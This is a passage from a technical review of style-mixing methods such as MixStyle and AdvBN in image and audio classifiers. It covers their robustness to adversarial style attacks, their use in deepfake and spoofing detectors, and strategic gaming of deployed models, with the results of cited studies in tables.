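| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 77.84 | 41.43 | 77.35 | 7.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97 | 54.02 | 84.01 | 8.64 |
| ImageNet, feature denoising | 51.25 | 12.50 | 54.00 | 1.25 |

The decoder alone did almost no harm, so the errors came from the search for a bad style. On ImageNet, the search cut accuracy to 1.25%, a tenth of the accuracy under PGD.

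These defences were built to resist small pixel changes. The style attack makes much larger ones, though people barely notice many of them. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, it changed some pixel values by 0.27 of their full range, compared with 0.03 for PGD. The decoder alone accounted for a change of 0.19.

A detector of adversarial images failed in a similar way. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.61% of PGD images but only 0.04% of style-attacked ones, a lower rate than the 0.95% at which it flagged ordinary images. The detector looks for unusual reactions to random noise, which the style-attacked images evidently did not produce.

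Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, adapted the style-attack method for use against models that the attacker cannot inspect. They computed the style change on some available models and checked it on others they had set aside. If the check failed, they allowed a larger change and tried again. They report that the resulting images also transfer well to adversarially robust models.

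Artists can use the same kind of change to protect their work. *StyleGuard* (2025) describes a way to alter pictures before publication so that image generators cannot easily learn to copy the artist's style. The method moves the pictures' feature means and variances away from their original values and towards those of a different style, such as abstract art. To make the protection work on unknown generators, it computes the change on several encoders at once.

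### Why random styles may miss the worst one

Literature searches found no comparable attack on a network trained with MixStyle, pAdaIN, DSU or EFDMix, although one may exist. None of the defences that Xu and colleagues attacked used feature-statistic mixing. A simple calculation suggests why random mixing might give only limited protection.

For ImageNet, Xu and colleagues altered a layer with 512 channels, which gives the attacker 1,024 statistics to adjust. Suppose moving any one of them by the permitted amount raises the loss by one unit in one direction and lowers it by one unit in the other. An attacker who chooses every direction correctly raises the loss by 1,024 units. Choosing directions at random changes the loss by zero on average, with a standard deviation of √1,024 = 32 units. Even a random draw five standard deviations above average, which would happen less than once in a million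 tries, adds only 160 units.

Real feature statistics differ in importance and interact, but the calculation shows that random styles can be much milder than the worst style of the same size. DSU resembles the random case because it adds separate noise to each channel, and MixStyle can vary the statistics even less freely.

Mixing could still help by making the network less sensitive to every statistic. If each one changed the loss by a tenth of a unit instead of one unit, the attacker's best result would fall from 1,024 units to about 102. MixStyle's accuracy on new artistic styles suggests that it reduces sensitivity somewhat, but doesn't show by how much in the directions an attacker would choose.

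### Training on the attack itself

Xu and colleagues also trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different attacks and tested each network against every attack. The HSV attack shifts an image's colours, and the semantic attack changes its texture. The last four columns show how often each attack succeeded, so lower numbers are better.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Style attack | HSV attack | Semantic attack | PGD |
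|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| On PGD | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| On the semantic attack | 76.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| On the style attack | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Training on the style attack gave the best protection against it and also helped against colour shifts, but PGD still succeeded 92.7% of the time. Training on PGD left networks vulnerable to the style attack. Training on the semantic attack greatly reduced PGD's success, but no network was robust to all four attacks.

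Using more search steps per attack during training also improved protection, up to a point. The style attack later succeeded 83.2% of the time after training with 50 steps, 78.0% with 100, and 73.7% with 200, but 400 steps brought almost no further improvement. The networks trained with 50 and 100 steps had trained for four times as many epochs, so shorter training cannot explain their weaker protection. A deeper network trained with 200 steps reduced the attack's success to 66.4%.

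This trend gives little reason to expect strong protection from MixStyle, which does no searching. The comparison is indirect because Xu and colleagues did not try training on random styles. They call their study preliminary and suggest that style attacks may be inherently harder to train against than pixel attacks.

### AdvBN and the worst style for a batch

AdvBN, short for Adversarial Batch Normalization, uses a similar search for a different purpose. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, wanted networks to cope with new lighting, textures and colours. They replaced the random statistics of earlier methods with the most damaging ones they could find within a limit. Their objective is

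minimise over θ: the average of { maximum over permitted δ of [ L(θ, altered features, y) + L(θ, original features, y) ] }

θ denotes the weights of the later layers, and δ the multipliers applied to each channel's mean and standard deviation. This change to the features has the same form as the main attack by Xu and colleagues, but AdvBN needs no decoder for training because the altered features go straight to the next layer.

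Training starts from a network that has already learned ImageNet. Shu and colleagues keep the early layers fixed and repeat these steps for every batch:

1. Pass the images through the early layers and compute each channel's mean over the batch.
2. Set starting values for the multipliers.
3. Move every multiplier by 0.2 in the direction that raises the later layers' error, and pull it back if it exceeds the limit. Do this six times.
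4. Apply the final multipliers, then adjust the later layers to reduce their error on both the altered and the original features.

The limit lets each multiplier range from −0.1 to 2.1, which is enough to more than double a channel's contrast, remove it or slightly reverse it. But all the images in a batch share one set of multipliers, so the search finds a style that is bad for the batch as a whole. An attacker with a single image could look for the style that is worst for that image.

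Shu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on four variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains images corrupted by effects such as noise, blur and fog, and its score is an error rate weighted by difficulty, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy on photographs with Instagram filters, on black-and-white sketches, and on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings (Stylized ImageNet).

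| Training | ImageNet-C error | Instagram filters | Sketches | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 67.2% | 24.1% | 7.4% |
| Pixel adversarial training | 73.7 | 68.2% | 25.3% | 9.1% |
| AdvBN | 72.7 | 69.5% | 27.9% | 11.9% |
| CutMix | 74.7 | 70.3% | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| CutMix and MoEx | 74.8 | 70.0% | 24.0% | 5.0% |
| CutMix and AdvBN | 72.1 | 70.9% | 27.2% | 8.2% |

AdvBN improved on standard training in every column and also outperformed adversarial training on pixels. The improvements are useful but modest, since the network with AdvBN still misclassified 88% of the repainted photographs.

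The MoEx model also used the patch-replacing method CutMix, so the fair comparison is with CutMix alone. Adding MoEx to CutMix made almost no difference to the scores, while adding AdvBN improved all four. This does not show that searching for styles beats random mixing in general, because MoEx trains the network to use the exchanged statistics and AdvBN trains it to ignore them.

MoEx did better on simulated driving scenes, where each network labeled every pixel. Shu and colleagues trained on one combination of road and conditions and tested on nine others. After training on a city in spring, the average overlap score in the unseen conditions was 32.6 for the plain network, 35.6 for MoEx and 38.9 for AdvBN. After training on a highway at dawn, the scores were 39.2, 41.1 and 42.6.

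AdvBN's position in the network affected its results, as MixStyle's had. In a separate comparison, moving it from the second stage to the third raised accuracy on sketches from 30.3% to 33.2%, while placing it in the fourth lowered accuracy to 26.1%. Shu and colleagues suggest this may be because later features are more abstract and starting later leaves fewer weights to train.

They also used AdvBN to create a test set, searching for harmful styles with VGG-19 and decoding the altered features into restyled copies of the ImageNet test images. A standard ResNet-50 classified one original image as a goldfinch with 99.9% confidence, but its top prediction for the restyled version was a mushroom. Accuracy fell consistently on the restyled images. Because the search targeted VGG-19, testing another network on these images shows only whether the attack transfers. An adaptive attack would repeat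 the search for each network, including any trained with AdvBN.

### Worst-case styles compared with MixStyle

Several other methods search for difficult styles, and some of their papers include direct comparisons with MixStyle.

*Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (Zhong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) attacks the colour channels of the image itself. It changes only six statistics per picture, the mean and standard deviation of red, green and blue, so it can alter colour and contrast but not texture. One gradient step makes the style harder for the network, which then trains on both the original and the altered picture.

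*Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* (Kim and Han, 2023) introduces RASP, which changes style inside the network. It chooses a wrong class at random and moves the image's statistics towards a style that makes that class more likely. Because very strong changes can damage the features, Kim and Han then blend the normalised features with those of the unaltered image, which restores some of the content while keeping the new style.

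*MaxStyle* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct worst-case version of MixStyle. It mixes the feature statistics of two heart scans and adds noise so that the result can fall outside the range between them. It then takes five gradient steps, adjusting the mixing weight and the noise to make the network perform worse. A decoder turns the altered features into a new scan, and the network trains on that scan as well as the original.

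Not every attempt succeeds. Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*, compared several methods on microscope images of cells. The networks had to identify which of more than 1,100 genetic changes the cells had received, using images from laboratory batches not used in training. One method, AdvStyle, searched for worst-case styles for each image. It shares its short name with the method by Zhong and colleagues but comes from another group.

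The table shows these comparisons. The street-scene and heart-scan scores measure the overlap between predicted and true areas, and the others are accuracies. All are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Plain network | Random styles | Worst-case styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real street scenes, trained on a video game | 27.4 | 34.6 (MixStyle) | 37.4 (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Heart scans, ten training subjects | 59.3 | 62.6 (MixStyle) | 74.2 (MaxStyle) |
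| Office-Home | 63.9 | 65.5 (MixStyle) | 67.3 (RASP) |
| PACS | 78.3 | 83.7 (MixStyle) | 84.7 (RASP) |
| Cell images, RxRx1 | 70.3 | 72.6 (DSU) | 71.3 (AdvStyle) |
| Cell images, RxRx1-WILDS | 28.7 | 32.9 (DSU) | 21.2 (AdvStyle) |

The street scenes give the cleanest comparison because Zhong and colleagues applied every method to the same image statistics. MixStyle achieved 72% of the improvement from searching for harmful styles. This result may not hold for MixStyle in its usual place inside the network, where it can also change texture. In the same set-up, searching for harmful pixel changes scored 34.0, slightly below MixStyle.

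MaxStyle's large advantage has several possible sources. Besides the search, it adds noise and trains on decoded scans, and ordinary MixStyle does neither. Chen and colleagues found that moving plain MixStyle into the image decoder made it more effective. With 70 training subjects, the gap between MaxStyle and MixStyle shrank from 11.6 points to 4.7.

RASP's advantage on PACS depends on its blending step. Without it, RASP scored 83.7, the same as MixStyle. StyleNeophile, which selects styles unlike those it has already used rather than styles that cause errors, scored higher than either at 85.5, but only 65.9 on Office-Home. The MixStyle figures match those published by Zhou and colleagues, whose plain network scored about one point higher than Kim and Han's on both datasets. MixStyle's gain over its own study's baseline is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

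On DomainNet, a much larger collection of about 587,000 images in six styles, RASP also raised average accuracy from 38.3% to 42.6%. Accuracy rose by 9.7 points on sketches but fell by 1.1 points on ordinary photographs.

A more harmful style does not necessarily make better training data. On the cell images in RxRx1-WILDS, random resampling with DSU gained 4.2 points, while the worst-case search lost 7.5. Tong and colleagues argue that uncontrolled attacks can make the network's features collapse, so that they no longer separate the classes. Small differences in brightness or texture may also help distinguish the classes in cell images.

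ABRA searches for styles shared by a laboratory batch and adds objectives to keep the classes apart. It reached 39.6% accuracy on RxRx1-WILDS. But accuracy on new images from the training batches rose even more, from 34.1% to 51.5%, so better classification in general may explain much of the benefit. Recomputing the normalisation statistics for each new batch, without searching for harmful styles, reached 40.4%.

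### Accuracy on new styles and protection from attackers

Apart from the cell images, these comparisons mostly support the claim that training on worst-case styles can improve accuracy under natural shift. They do not test whether the same training stops an attacker. Kim and Han used standard benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues used scans from other hospitals and scans with simulated imaging faults. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *StyleAdv*, use gradients to find difficult styles for networks that must learn new classes from a few examples. They say they aim to handle visual shift, whereas earlier attacks aimed to mislead models.

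The two aims can favour different settings. RASP stops searching when the network's confidence in the right answer falls below 80%, which often happens before the network makes a mistake. On Office-Home, Kim and Han found that running all five search steps regardless of confidence lowered average accuracy from 67.3% to 65.7%. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points on clip art, the hardest domain, but fell by 2.8 points on product pictures.

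In Xu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, protection improved as the search became longer, up to about 200 steps. But training on their attack lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 92.1% to 82.4%. A developer who tuned RASP for average accuracy on Office-Home would choose the weaker search, even if the stronger one protected better against an attacker.

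## Forgery and spoofing detection

Forgery detectors decide whether a face or voice is genuine, so their most important inputs come from people trying to fool them. Researchers already use feature-statistic mixing in these detectors. They usually test it on datasets or forgery methods left out of training, which measures how well the detector handles unfamiliar forgeries but not how well it resists deliberate attacks.

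A high score on unseen forgeries is evidence of domain generalisation, with forgery methods as the domains, but it is little evidence of robustness to an adaptive attacker. When a fixed test set contains a new face-swapping method, nobody made those fakes to beat the particular detector being tested, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps changing a fake until that detector accepts it. In an intermediate case, the attacker tunes fakes on a stand-in detector and hopes that they fool the real one too.

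### Mixing styles among fakes only

In *Open-Set Deepfake Detection*, Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and manipulated videos, and tested them on four other collections. The networks mistook fakes for real faces far more often than they mistook real faces for fakes. Kong and colleagues concluded that the collections differ much more in their forgeries than in their real faces.

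Their method, forgery style mixture, therefore applies MixStyle only to the fakes. FaceForensics++ contains 1,000 real videos and four manipulated versions of each. Deepfakes and FaceSwap replace the face, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures transfer expressions. The method processes each training batch as follows.

1. It sorts the images into real faces and the different types of forgery.
2. It leaves the real faces alone and pairs each fake with one made by a different method.
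3. It mixes the two fakes' means and standard deviations, using MixStyle's usual settings.
4. It passes the real faces and the mixed fakes to the classifier.

The mixing happens after the last block, just before the classifier. On PACS, mixing that late blurred the classes and lowered accuracy. Here both samples in each mixed pair are fake, so mixing cannot give a fake the statistics of a real face. This may be why mixing late does no obvious harm.

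The full system also uses ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and keeps the pretrained weights fixed. Training adjusts only 1.34 million added parameters, compared with 85.8 million in the plain network. Some are in LoRA layers, which make small corrections to the transformer's attention weights, and others are in adapters, which compare each position with its neighbours to find fine local irregularities. Another loss pulls the features of real faces together and pushes those of fakes away from them.

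Kong and colleagues mainly report AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake face as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. In one test, they trained on three forgery methods and tested on a fourth. All four methods start from the same set of real videos, so the forgery method changes while the recording conditions stay similar.

| Forgery method held out | Plain ViT-B | Full system |
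|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 0.771 | 0.962 |
| Face2Face | 0.656 | 0.932 |
| FaceSwap | 0.510 | 0.698 |
| NeuralTextures | 0.554 | 0.781 |
| Average | 0.623 | 0.843 |

The average improved greatly, but a forger can choose which forgery tool to use. A forger who tried all four would soon settle on FaceSwap, where the detector scores a real face as more likely to be fake than a forged one about 30% of the time. This requires no gradients or knowledge of how the detector works.

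In a second test, the system was trained on all four methods and evaluated on six other datasets. The additions raised average AUC from 0.739 to 0.823, with gains on individual datasets ranging from 0.007 to 0.161. The choice of pretrained network mattered about as much. CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, reached 0.812 without the additions and 0.873 with them.

Results also varied by type of forgery on DF40, a newer collection of 40 forgery methods. The ViT-B system scored 0.825 on face swaps but only 0.648 on transferred expressions. Kong and colleagues saw a similar weakness on heavily compressed Face2Face videos. They suggest that their method captures odd appearance better than odd expressions and movement, which is plausible because it mixes summary statistics of single images.

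### How much the mixing contributes

The gains above come from the whole system. Kong and colleagues also added its parts separately and measured average AUC on unseen forgery methods.

| Parts added to ViT-B | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.623 |
| Mixing | 0.795 |
| LoRA | 0.816 |
| Adapters | 0.825 |
| LoRA and adapters | 0.832 |
| LoRA, adapters and mixing | 0.836 |
| LoRA, adapters, mixing and the extra loss | 0.843 |

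With LoRA and the adapters in place, mixing adds only 0.004 of the total AUC improvement of 0.220. Without them it appears to add 0.172, but part of that gain may come from keeping the pretrained weights fixed. When Kong and colleagues trained every weight of the full system, its AUC dropped from 0.843 to 0.682, and they had trained the plain ViT-B in the same way. If they also trained every weight of the mixing-only version, it is unclear why it did much better than the fully trained system, which includes mixing too.

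Mixing seems to help more on new datasets, but the results vary between runs. The table compares the full system with and without mixing on three datasets. The last column gives the average and standard deviation over seven runs with different random seeds.

| Dataset | Without mixing | With mixing, main result | With mixing, seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 0.808 | 0.834 | 0.796 ± 0.018 |
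| DeeperForensics | 0.942 | 0.955 | 0.952 ± 0.006 |
| WildDeepfake | 0.767 | 0.785 | 0.767 ± 0.010 |

The main result on Celeb-DF is about two standard deviations above the seven-run average, which is lower than the score without mixing. On WildDeepfake, the average with mixing is level with the score without it, and mixing keeps an advantage only on DeeperForensics. The scores without mixing may also be high by chance, so a fair comparison would need several runs of both versions.

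The gain grew with the number of forgery methods available to mix. Averaged over the three datasets, it was 0.005 with two methods, 0.014 with three and 0.019 with four. This agrees with the PACS experiments, where mixing across visibly different domains helped most.

Kong and colleagues also emphasise that mixing reduced the share of fakes passed as real on Celeb-DF from 30.7% to 22.8%. But overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 75.1%. If half the test images were fake, the extra fakes caught should have raised accuracy by 3.9 points instead of 2.2, so the detector must also have wrongly flagged about an additional 3.5% of the real faces. Some of the drop in missed fakes would then come from the detector labelling more faces as fake, whether or not they were.

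The robustness tests covered blur, two kinds of noise, blocked-out patches, brightening and darkening, each at five strengths. On average, the system withstood these distortions better than the detectors it was compared with, although its performance fell at the highest strength. The ViT-B version was less robust to brightening than EfficientNet-B4, an ordinary convolutional network. None of the six distortions depends on the detector's gradients or outputs, so the tests measure how well the system handles poor image quality and don't show how it would handle an attacker.

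### When the statistics are the evidence

Forgery style mixture leaves real faces out of the mixing, which makes sense because a fake's "style" may be what distinguishes it from a real face. In object recognition, by contrast, a picture of a dog can change style and still show a dog.

Suppose a channel responds to moiré, the pattern of fine bands that often appears when a camera films a screen. Its mean is 4 for a live face and 10 for a face replayed on a tablet. Ordinary MixStyle might move each face's mean close to the other's while keeping the labels "live" and "spoof" unchanged. The network would then learn to ignore moiré, even though it is a useful clue for detecting replays.

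Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *Domain Generalization via Shuffled Style Assembly for Face Anti-Spoofing* that AdaIN can transfer the marks of a spoof to a picture of a live face. They conclude that style contains both evidence of spoofing and irrelevant traces of the camera or room. Their network, SSAN, uses the live and spoof labels to separate the two.

1. One branch extracts content features, and training makes these similar across datasets.
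2. Another branch extracts style features from several layers.
3. AdaIN layers combine each face's content with its own style and, separately, with the style of a randomly chosen face.
4. If the two faces have the same label, the loss pulls the shuffled combination towards the original. If one is live and the other a spoof, the loss pushes them apart.

In SSAN, a live face given a spoof's style must stop resembling a live face, while swapping one live style for another should make little difference. Without the step that uses the labels, SSAN's average error on four standard datasets rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. The error rate is the average of the share of live faces rejected and the share of spoofs accepted.

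Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *CFPL-FAS*, assume nearly the opposite. They hold that evidence of spoofing lies mostly in the content and that style mostly interferes, and they cite SSAN in support. In their system, which builds on CLIP, two small transformers convert an image's content and style into prompts for CLIP's text encoder, whose output reweights the image features. During training, CFPL-FAS applies MixStyle to the statistics that feed the style prompts.

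One of their own experiments fits this assumption poorly. With OULU-NPU held out, the system's error was 5.12% with only the content prompts, 4.84% with only the style prompts, and 3.33% with both. The image features were available in every case, so this does not prove that the statistics themselves reveal spoofs. But the style branch was at least as useful as the content branch, which would be surprising if style were mostly interference.

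Other face detectors also restrict what they mix. *Transcending Forgery Specificity with Latent Space Augmentation for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2023) blends whole feature maps from different forgery methods and pushes some fakes further from the average of their type. It keeps real faces separate so that the wider range of fakes doesn't include features of real ones. It can also produce features outside the range of the training fakes, which ordinary statistic mixing cannot do.

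### New cameras and new kinds of spoof

The four standard anti-spoofing datasets all consist mainly of printed photos and screen replays, so holding one out for testing mostly shows whether a detector works with new cameras, rooms and people. CFPL-FAS had an average error of 3.6% on this test. Its error was 10.9% on three other datasets, which include more people and more varied attacks.

The difference is larger under a stricter measure. With the error rate on one class held to 1%, CFPL-FAS correctly classified 84.0% of the other class on the four standard datasets, but only 29.2% on the other three. The two groups of datasets differ in more than their attacks, so new kinds of spoof probably explain only part of this gap.

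Adding mixing slightly reduced CFPL-FAS's average error across both tests, from 7.50% to 7.08%. Extra training data helped more on the test with varied attacks, where adding the large CelebA-Spoof dataset reduced the error from 10.9% to 7.0%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues built a harder test from twelve datasets covering masks, make-up and waxworks as well as photos and screens. They first trained and tested on all twelve, then trained on six and tested on the other six. The table gives the percentage of spoofs caught when the detector is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of live faces. SSDG-R is an earlier domain-generalisation method, and all three detectors use an 18-layer network.

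| Training and test data | Plain network | SSDG-R | SSAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve datasets in both | 89.3 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| First six, tested on the other six | 17.5 | 3.3 | 25.6 |
| Other six, tested on the first six | 41.5 | 7.2 | 47.1 |

SSAN was the best of the three, but in the second row it missed about three-quarters of the spoofs. Its results also varied widely between test datasets, with standard deviations of 18 and 34 points in the last two rows.

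SSDG-R's average error on the standard test, which uses new cameras, was 11.3%, close to SSAN's 9.8%. But on the harder test, which combines new cameras with new attacks, it caught far fewer spoofs than the plain network. A good result on the standard test evidently does not show that a method can handle both changes together.

### Fakes in circulation

People already use deepfakes to steal large sums. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Beheshti, Rostami and Chen, 2026) cites a case from early 2024 in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call where every other participant was a deepfake, and authorised $25 million in transfers.

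Detectors that do very well on laboratory fakes can fail on fakes found online. Beheshti and colleagues report that AASIST, a widely used speech detector, had an equal error rate of 0.83% on a 2019 benchmark but 34.8% on In-The-Wild, a collection of online fakes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine recordings, and guessing would give 50%.

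Large-scale pretraining has closed much of this gap. Beheshti and colleagues trained a small classifier on four layers of XLS-R, a speech model pretrained on a large multilingual collection of recordings, and the error on In-The-Wild fell to 4.9%. That figure is somewhat optimistic for unseen fakes, because they chose the layers partly by testing them on In-The-Wild itself. But they also cite an earlier study in which a single layer of XLS-R reached an error of 5.6%.

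Their method of choosing layers is also relevant to the risk that mixing removes evidence of forgery. They reduced each recording to the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of every feature over time, and trained a classifier on those numbers alone. A linear classifier did little better than guessing on new datasets, so they used decision trees to rank the layers. These rankings led to a good detector, which suggests that the statistics contain some evidence of forgery, though not in a simple form.

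*DG-SED* (2024), an audio version of MixStyle for recognising everyday sounds, mixes statistics separately for each frequency instead of each channel, because recording conditions show up more clearly by frequency. Evidence that speech is fake may show up there too. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that artefacts of neural speech synthesis are concentrated between 4 and 8 kHz. Mixing statistics at those frequencies between genuine and fake recordings could hide the artefacts.

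*Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection via Latent Space Refinement and Augmentation* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by altering only fakes, as Kong and colleagues do for faces. It changes the whole feature vector instead of mixing its statistics. Combining five kinds of change reduced average error on four datasets from 3.03% to 2.42%, and error on In-The-Wild from 6.58% to 5.92%.

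In separate tests, going beyond the range of the training examples worked better than staying within it. Pushing each fake further from the centre of its group reduced average error to 2.60%. Blending pairs of fakes, which stays within that range as MixStyle does, reduced it only to 2.93% and did not help on In-The-Wild.

In real recordings, the background sound may also be fake. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, tested detectors on mixtures in which the speech and the background could each be real or fake. Every detector was better at spotting fake backgrounds than fake speech. Ge et al. attribute most of this gap to poor performance on a type of fake speech missing from the training data.

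Researchers sometimes call ordinary changes to a recording "attacks". The "model-agnostic attacks" in *MixedTruth* (2026) are compression, reverberation and changes in background volume. After MP3, AAC or Opus compression, its detector misclassified between 3.2% and 4.3% of recordings. This result is relevant to fakes shared online, but it doesn't measure how well the detector handles an attacker who alters a fake after it is caught.

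### ASVspoof 5 and attacks tuned on detectors

ASVspoof 5, a public contest in detecting fake speech, comes closer to an adaptive attack. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how organisers and volunteers created the contest's test data.

1. A first group of volunteers built speech-synthesis systems, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on their output.
2. A second group cloned people's voices, checked how well the clones fooled the stand-ins, and tuned their systems accordingly.
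3. The tuned systems then cloned the voices of new speakers, and some of the results received an additional adversarial filter.

The test set contains 16 types of attack, none of which appears in the training data. Seven include an adversarial filter. Four of these use Malafide, which targets the fake-speech detector, while the other three use only Malacopula, which targets the system that recognises the speaker.

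These attacks severely degraded the performance of the organisers' baseline detectors, and the contestants' entries did much better. But the two main baselines, AASIST and RawNet2, have the same designs as two of the stand-in detectors on which the attacks were tuned, and their training data came from the same first group of volunteers. The attacks were therefore nearly tuned on the baselines themselves. Some entries may have done better because they differed from the stand-ins, an advantage that would disappear if an attacker tuned fakes on the entry itself.

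*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the results of 53 teams. Many systems performed well overall, but performance fell under the adversarial attacks. Literature searches found no entry that used MixStyle or a closely related method, although one may exist, so the contest provides no direct evidence about statistic mixing.

*Malafide* (2023), which introduced the filter aimed at detectors, found that the attack's success depends heavily on the detector. Its tests paired each detector with a speaker-recognition system and trained filters on one detector at a time. The system with a self-supervised speech model was fully robust to filters trained on a different detector, while the one with RawNet2 was always vulnerable to them. Attackers are also limited in how long they can make the filter, because longer filters distorted the speech so much that it no longer passed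 as the target speaker's voice.

A comparable test of forgery style mixture would involve tuning fakes against the trained detector and checking that they still look like the intended person. Running the same attack on a version trained without mixing would show whether mixing makes any difference.

Some detectors' training includes a search for their weaknesses. In *Improving Deepfake Detection with Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Data Augmentation*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a second network to choose among seven ways of making fake faces, and reward it partly for fakes that the current detector mistakes for real. The training data therefore respond to the detector, unlike MixStyle's random pairs, but the network can choose only from those seven methods.

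Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* that adversarial training made speech spoofing detectors more resistant to adversarial examples. Cui and colleagues also use adversarial training, but alter only a chosen band of frequencies. Each training step runs a five-step PGD attack on that band, and the detector learns from both the original and the altered recording. Its average equal error rate was 1.51% on three collections of existing fakes, whose makers had not tuned them against this detector.

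## When people respond to the deployed model

Loan applicants, job candidates and online sellers, like a forger trying to fool a detector, want a particular output from the model that evaluates them. But many of them break no rules, and few will do whatever it takes to get that output. They weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort and expense of changing their inputs. How much MixStyle helps therefore depends partly on that effort and expense, which its training doesn't take into account.

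### Costs, benefits and the best response

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model this as a game with two moves. An institution first publishes a classifier f, which outputs +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A person with features x, who knows f, can then change them to other values x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The person's best response is

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′)

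Moving from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is a gain of 2. A rejected person therefore makes the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance if its cost is less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. The institution wants the decisions it makes after everyone has responded to be right for the people as they originally were.

Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but books are fairly cheap, and parents who know that the school counts them can buy books nobody reads. Suppose 100 children have many books at home and 80 of them would do well. If the families of another 100 children buy books to qualify, and 30 of those children would do well, the success rate among children with many books falls from 80% to 55%. The school still counts the books correctly, but the count predicts success less well than it did in the training data.

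Hardt and colleagues design their classifier around how hard each feature is to change. In the simplest case, it gives little weight to features that are easy to change and sets its decision threshold to allow for the gaming that remains. They tested it on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers can easily change a message's length but lose income if they remove its web link. Against simulated spammers, their classifier outperformed a standard one even when the spammers changed little and the assumptions about how hard features are to change were partly wrong.

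MixStyle instead reduces reliance on feature statistics because they vary between training images. The two approaches treat style the same way when it happens to be easy to change, as it is for anyone with a photo filter. They differ in how they treat a feature that looks the same in every training domain but is very easy to fake.

### An example with three features

Suppose an online marketplace scores sellers' product photos and promotes those that reach a certain bar. The score adds up the quality of the product shown (content), the colour and sharpness of the picture (style), and a third cue, such as a luxury brand's box in the background:

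score = content + style + 0.5 × cue

One seller is 1 point short of promotion, which is worth 1 to them. Improving the product costs 2 per unit, restyling the photo costs 0.2, and adding to the cue costs 0.3. Gaining one point through a feature costs its cost per unit divided by its weight. Suppose training with MixStyle cuts the weight on style from 1 to 0.1 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

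| Feature | Cost per unit | Price of one point, plain training | Price of one point, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Style | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Other cue | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under plain training, the seller restyles the photo for 0.2 and comes out 0.8 ahead. With mixing, restyling alone takes ten units and costs 2, more than promotion is worth. But the seller can still change the other cue by two units for 0.6, which gets the product promoted without improving it and leaves the seller 0.4 ahead.

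Mixing does stop some other sellers. Without mixing, each point costs 0.2, and anyone less than 5 points short gains by restyling. With mixing, each point costs 0.6 and the limit falls to about 1.7 points, so sellers between 1.7 and 5 points short now give up. If the model ignored the other cue as well, only sellers less than half a point short would gain from any change. Mixing would make no difference if the other cue had been the cheapest route from the start, for instance at 0.05 per unit, or 0.1 per point.

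The other weights may also change, because a network that can no longer rely on style may rely more on whatever else predicts the label. If the weight on the cue rose from 0.5 to 1, gaining a point through the cue would cost 0.3, and sellers up to 3.3 points short could make up the difference. Much of the protection gained on style would then be lost.

Sellers could use a language model to do this arithmetic. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) considers people who ask one how to divide their effort among the features in a decision rule. Such advice could make gaming practical for people who would not have worked out alone how to game the rule with the least effort.

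### A model that changes its own data

*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, puts this dependence into the definition of a model's error. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. The quantity to minimise, the performative risk, is

PR(θ) = the average of L(θ, z) over examples z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice because the weights determine both the predictions and the examples. Strategic classification is a special case in which D(θ) comes from taking each person in the original population, computing their best response to θ, and keeping their original label.

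A held-out domain such as the PACS sketches is the same whichever model is trained, and MixStyle prepares the model for it by recombining the styles of the source domains. In the marketplace, the photos depend on the model. Sellers restyle them if the model relies on style, and include luxury boxes if it does not. Training on a wider range of styles would not prepare the model for the boxes, and would make them more likely to appear because sellers would gain less from restyling.

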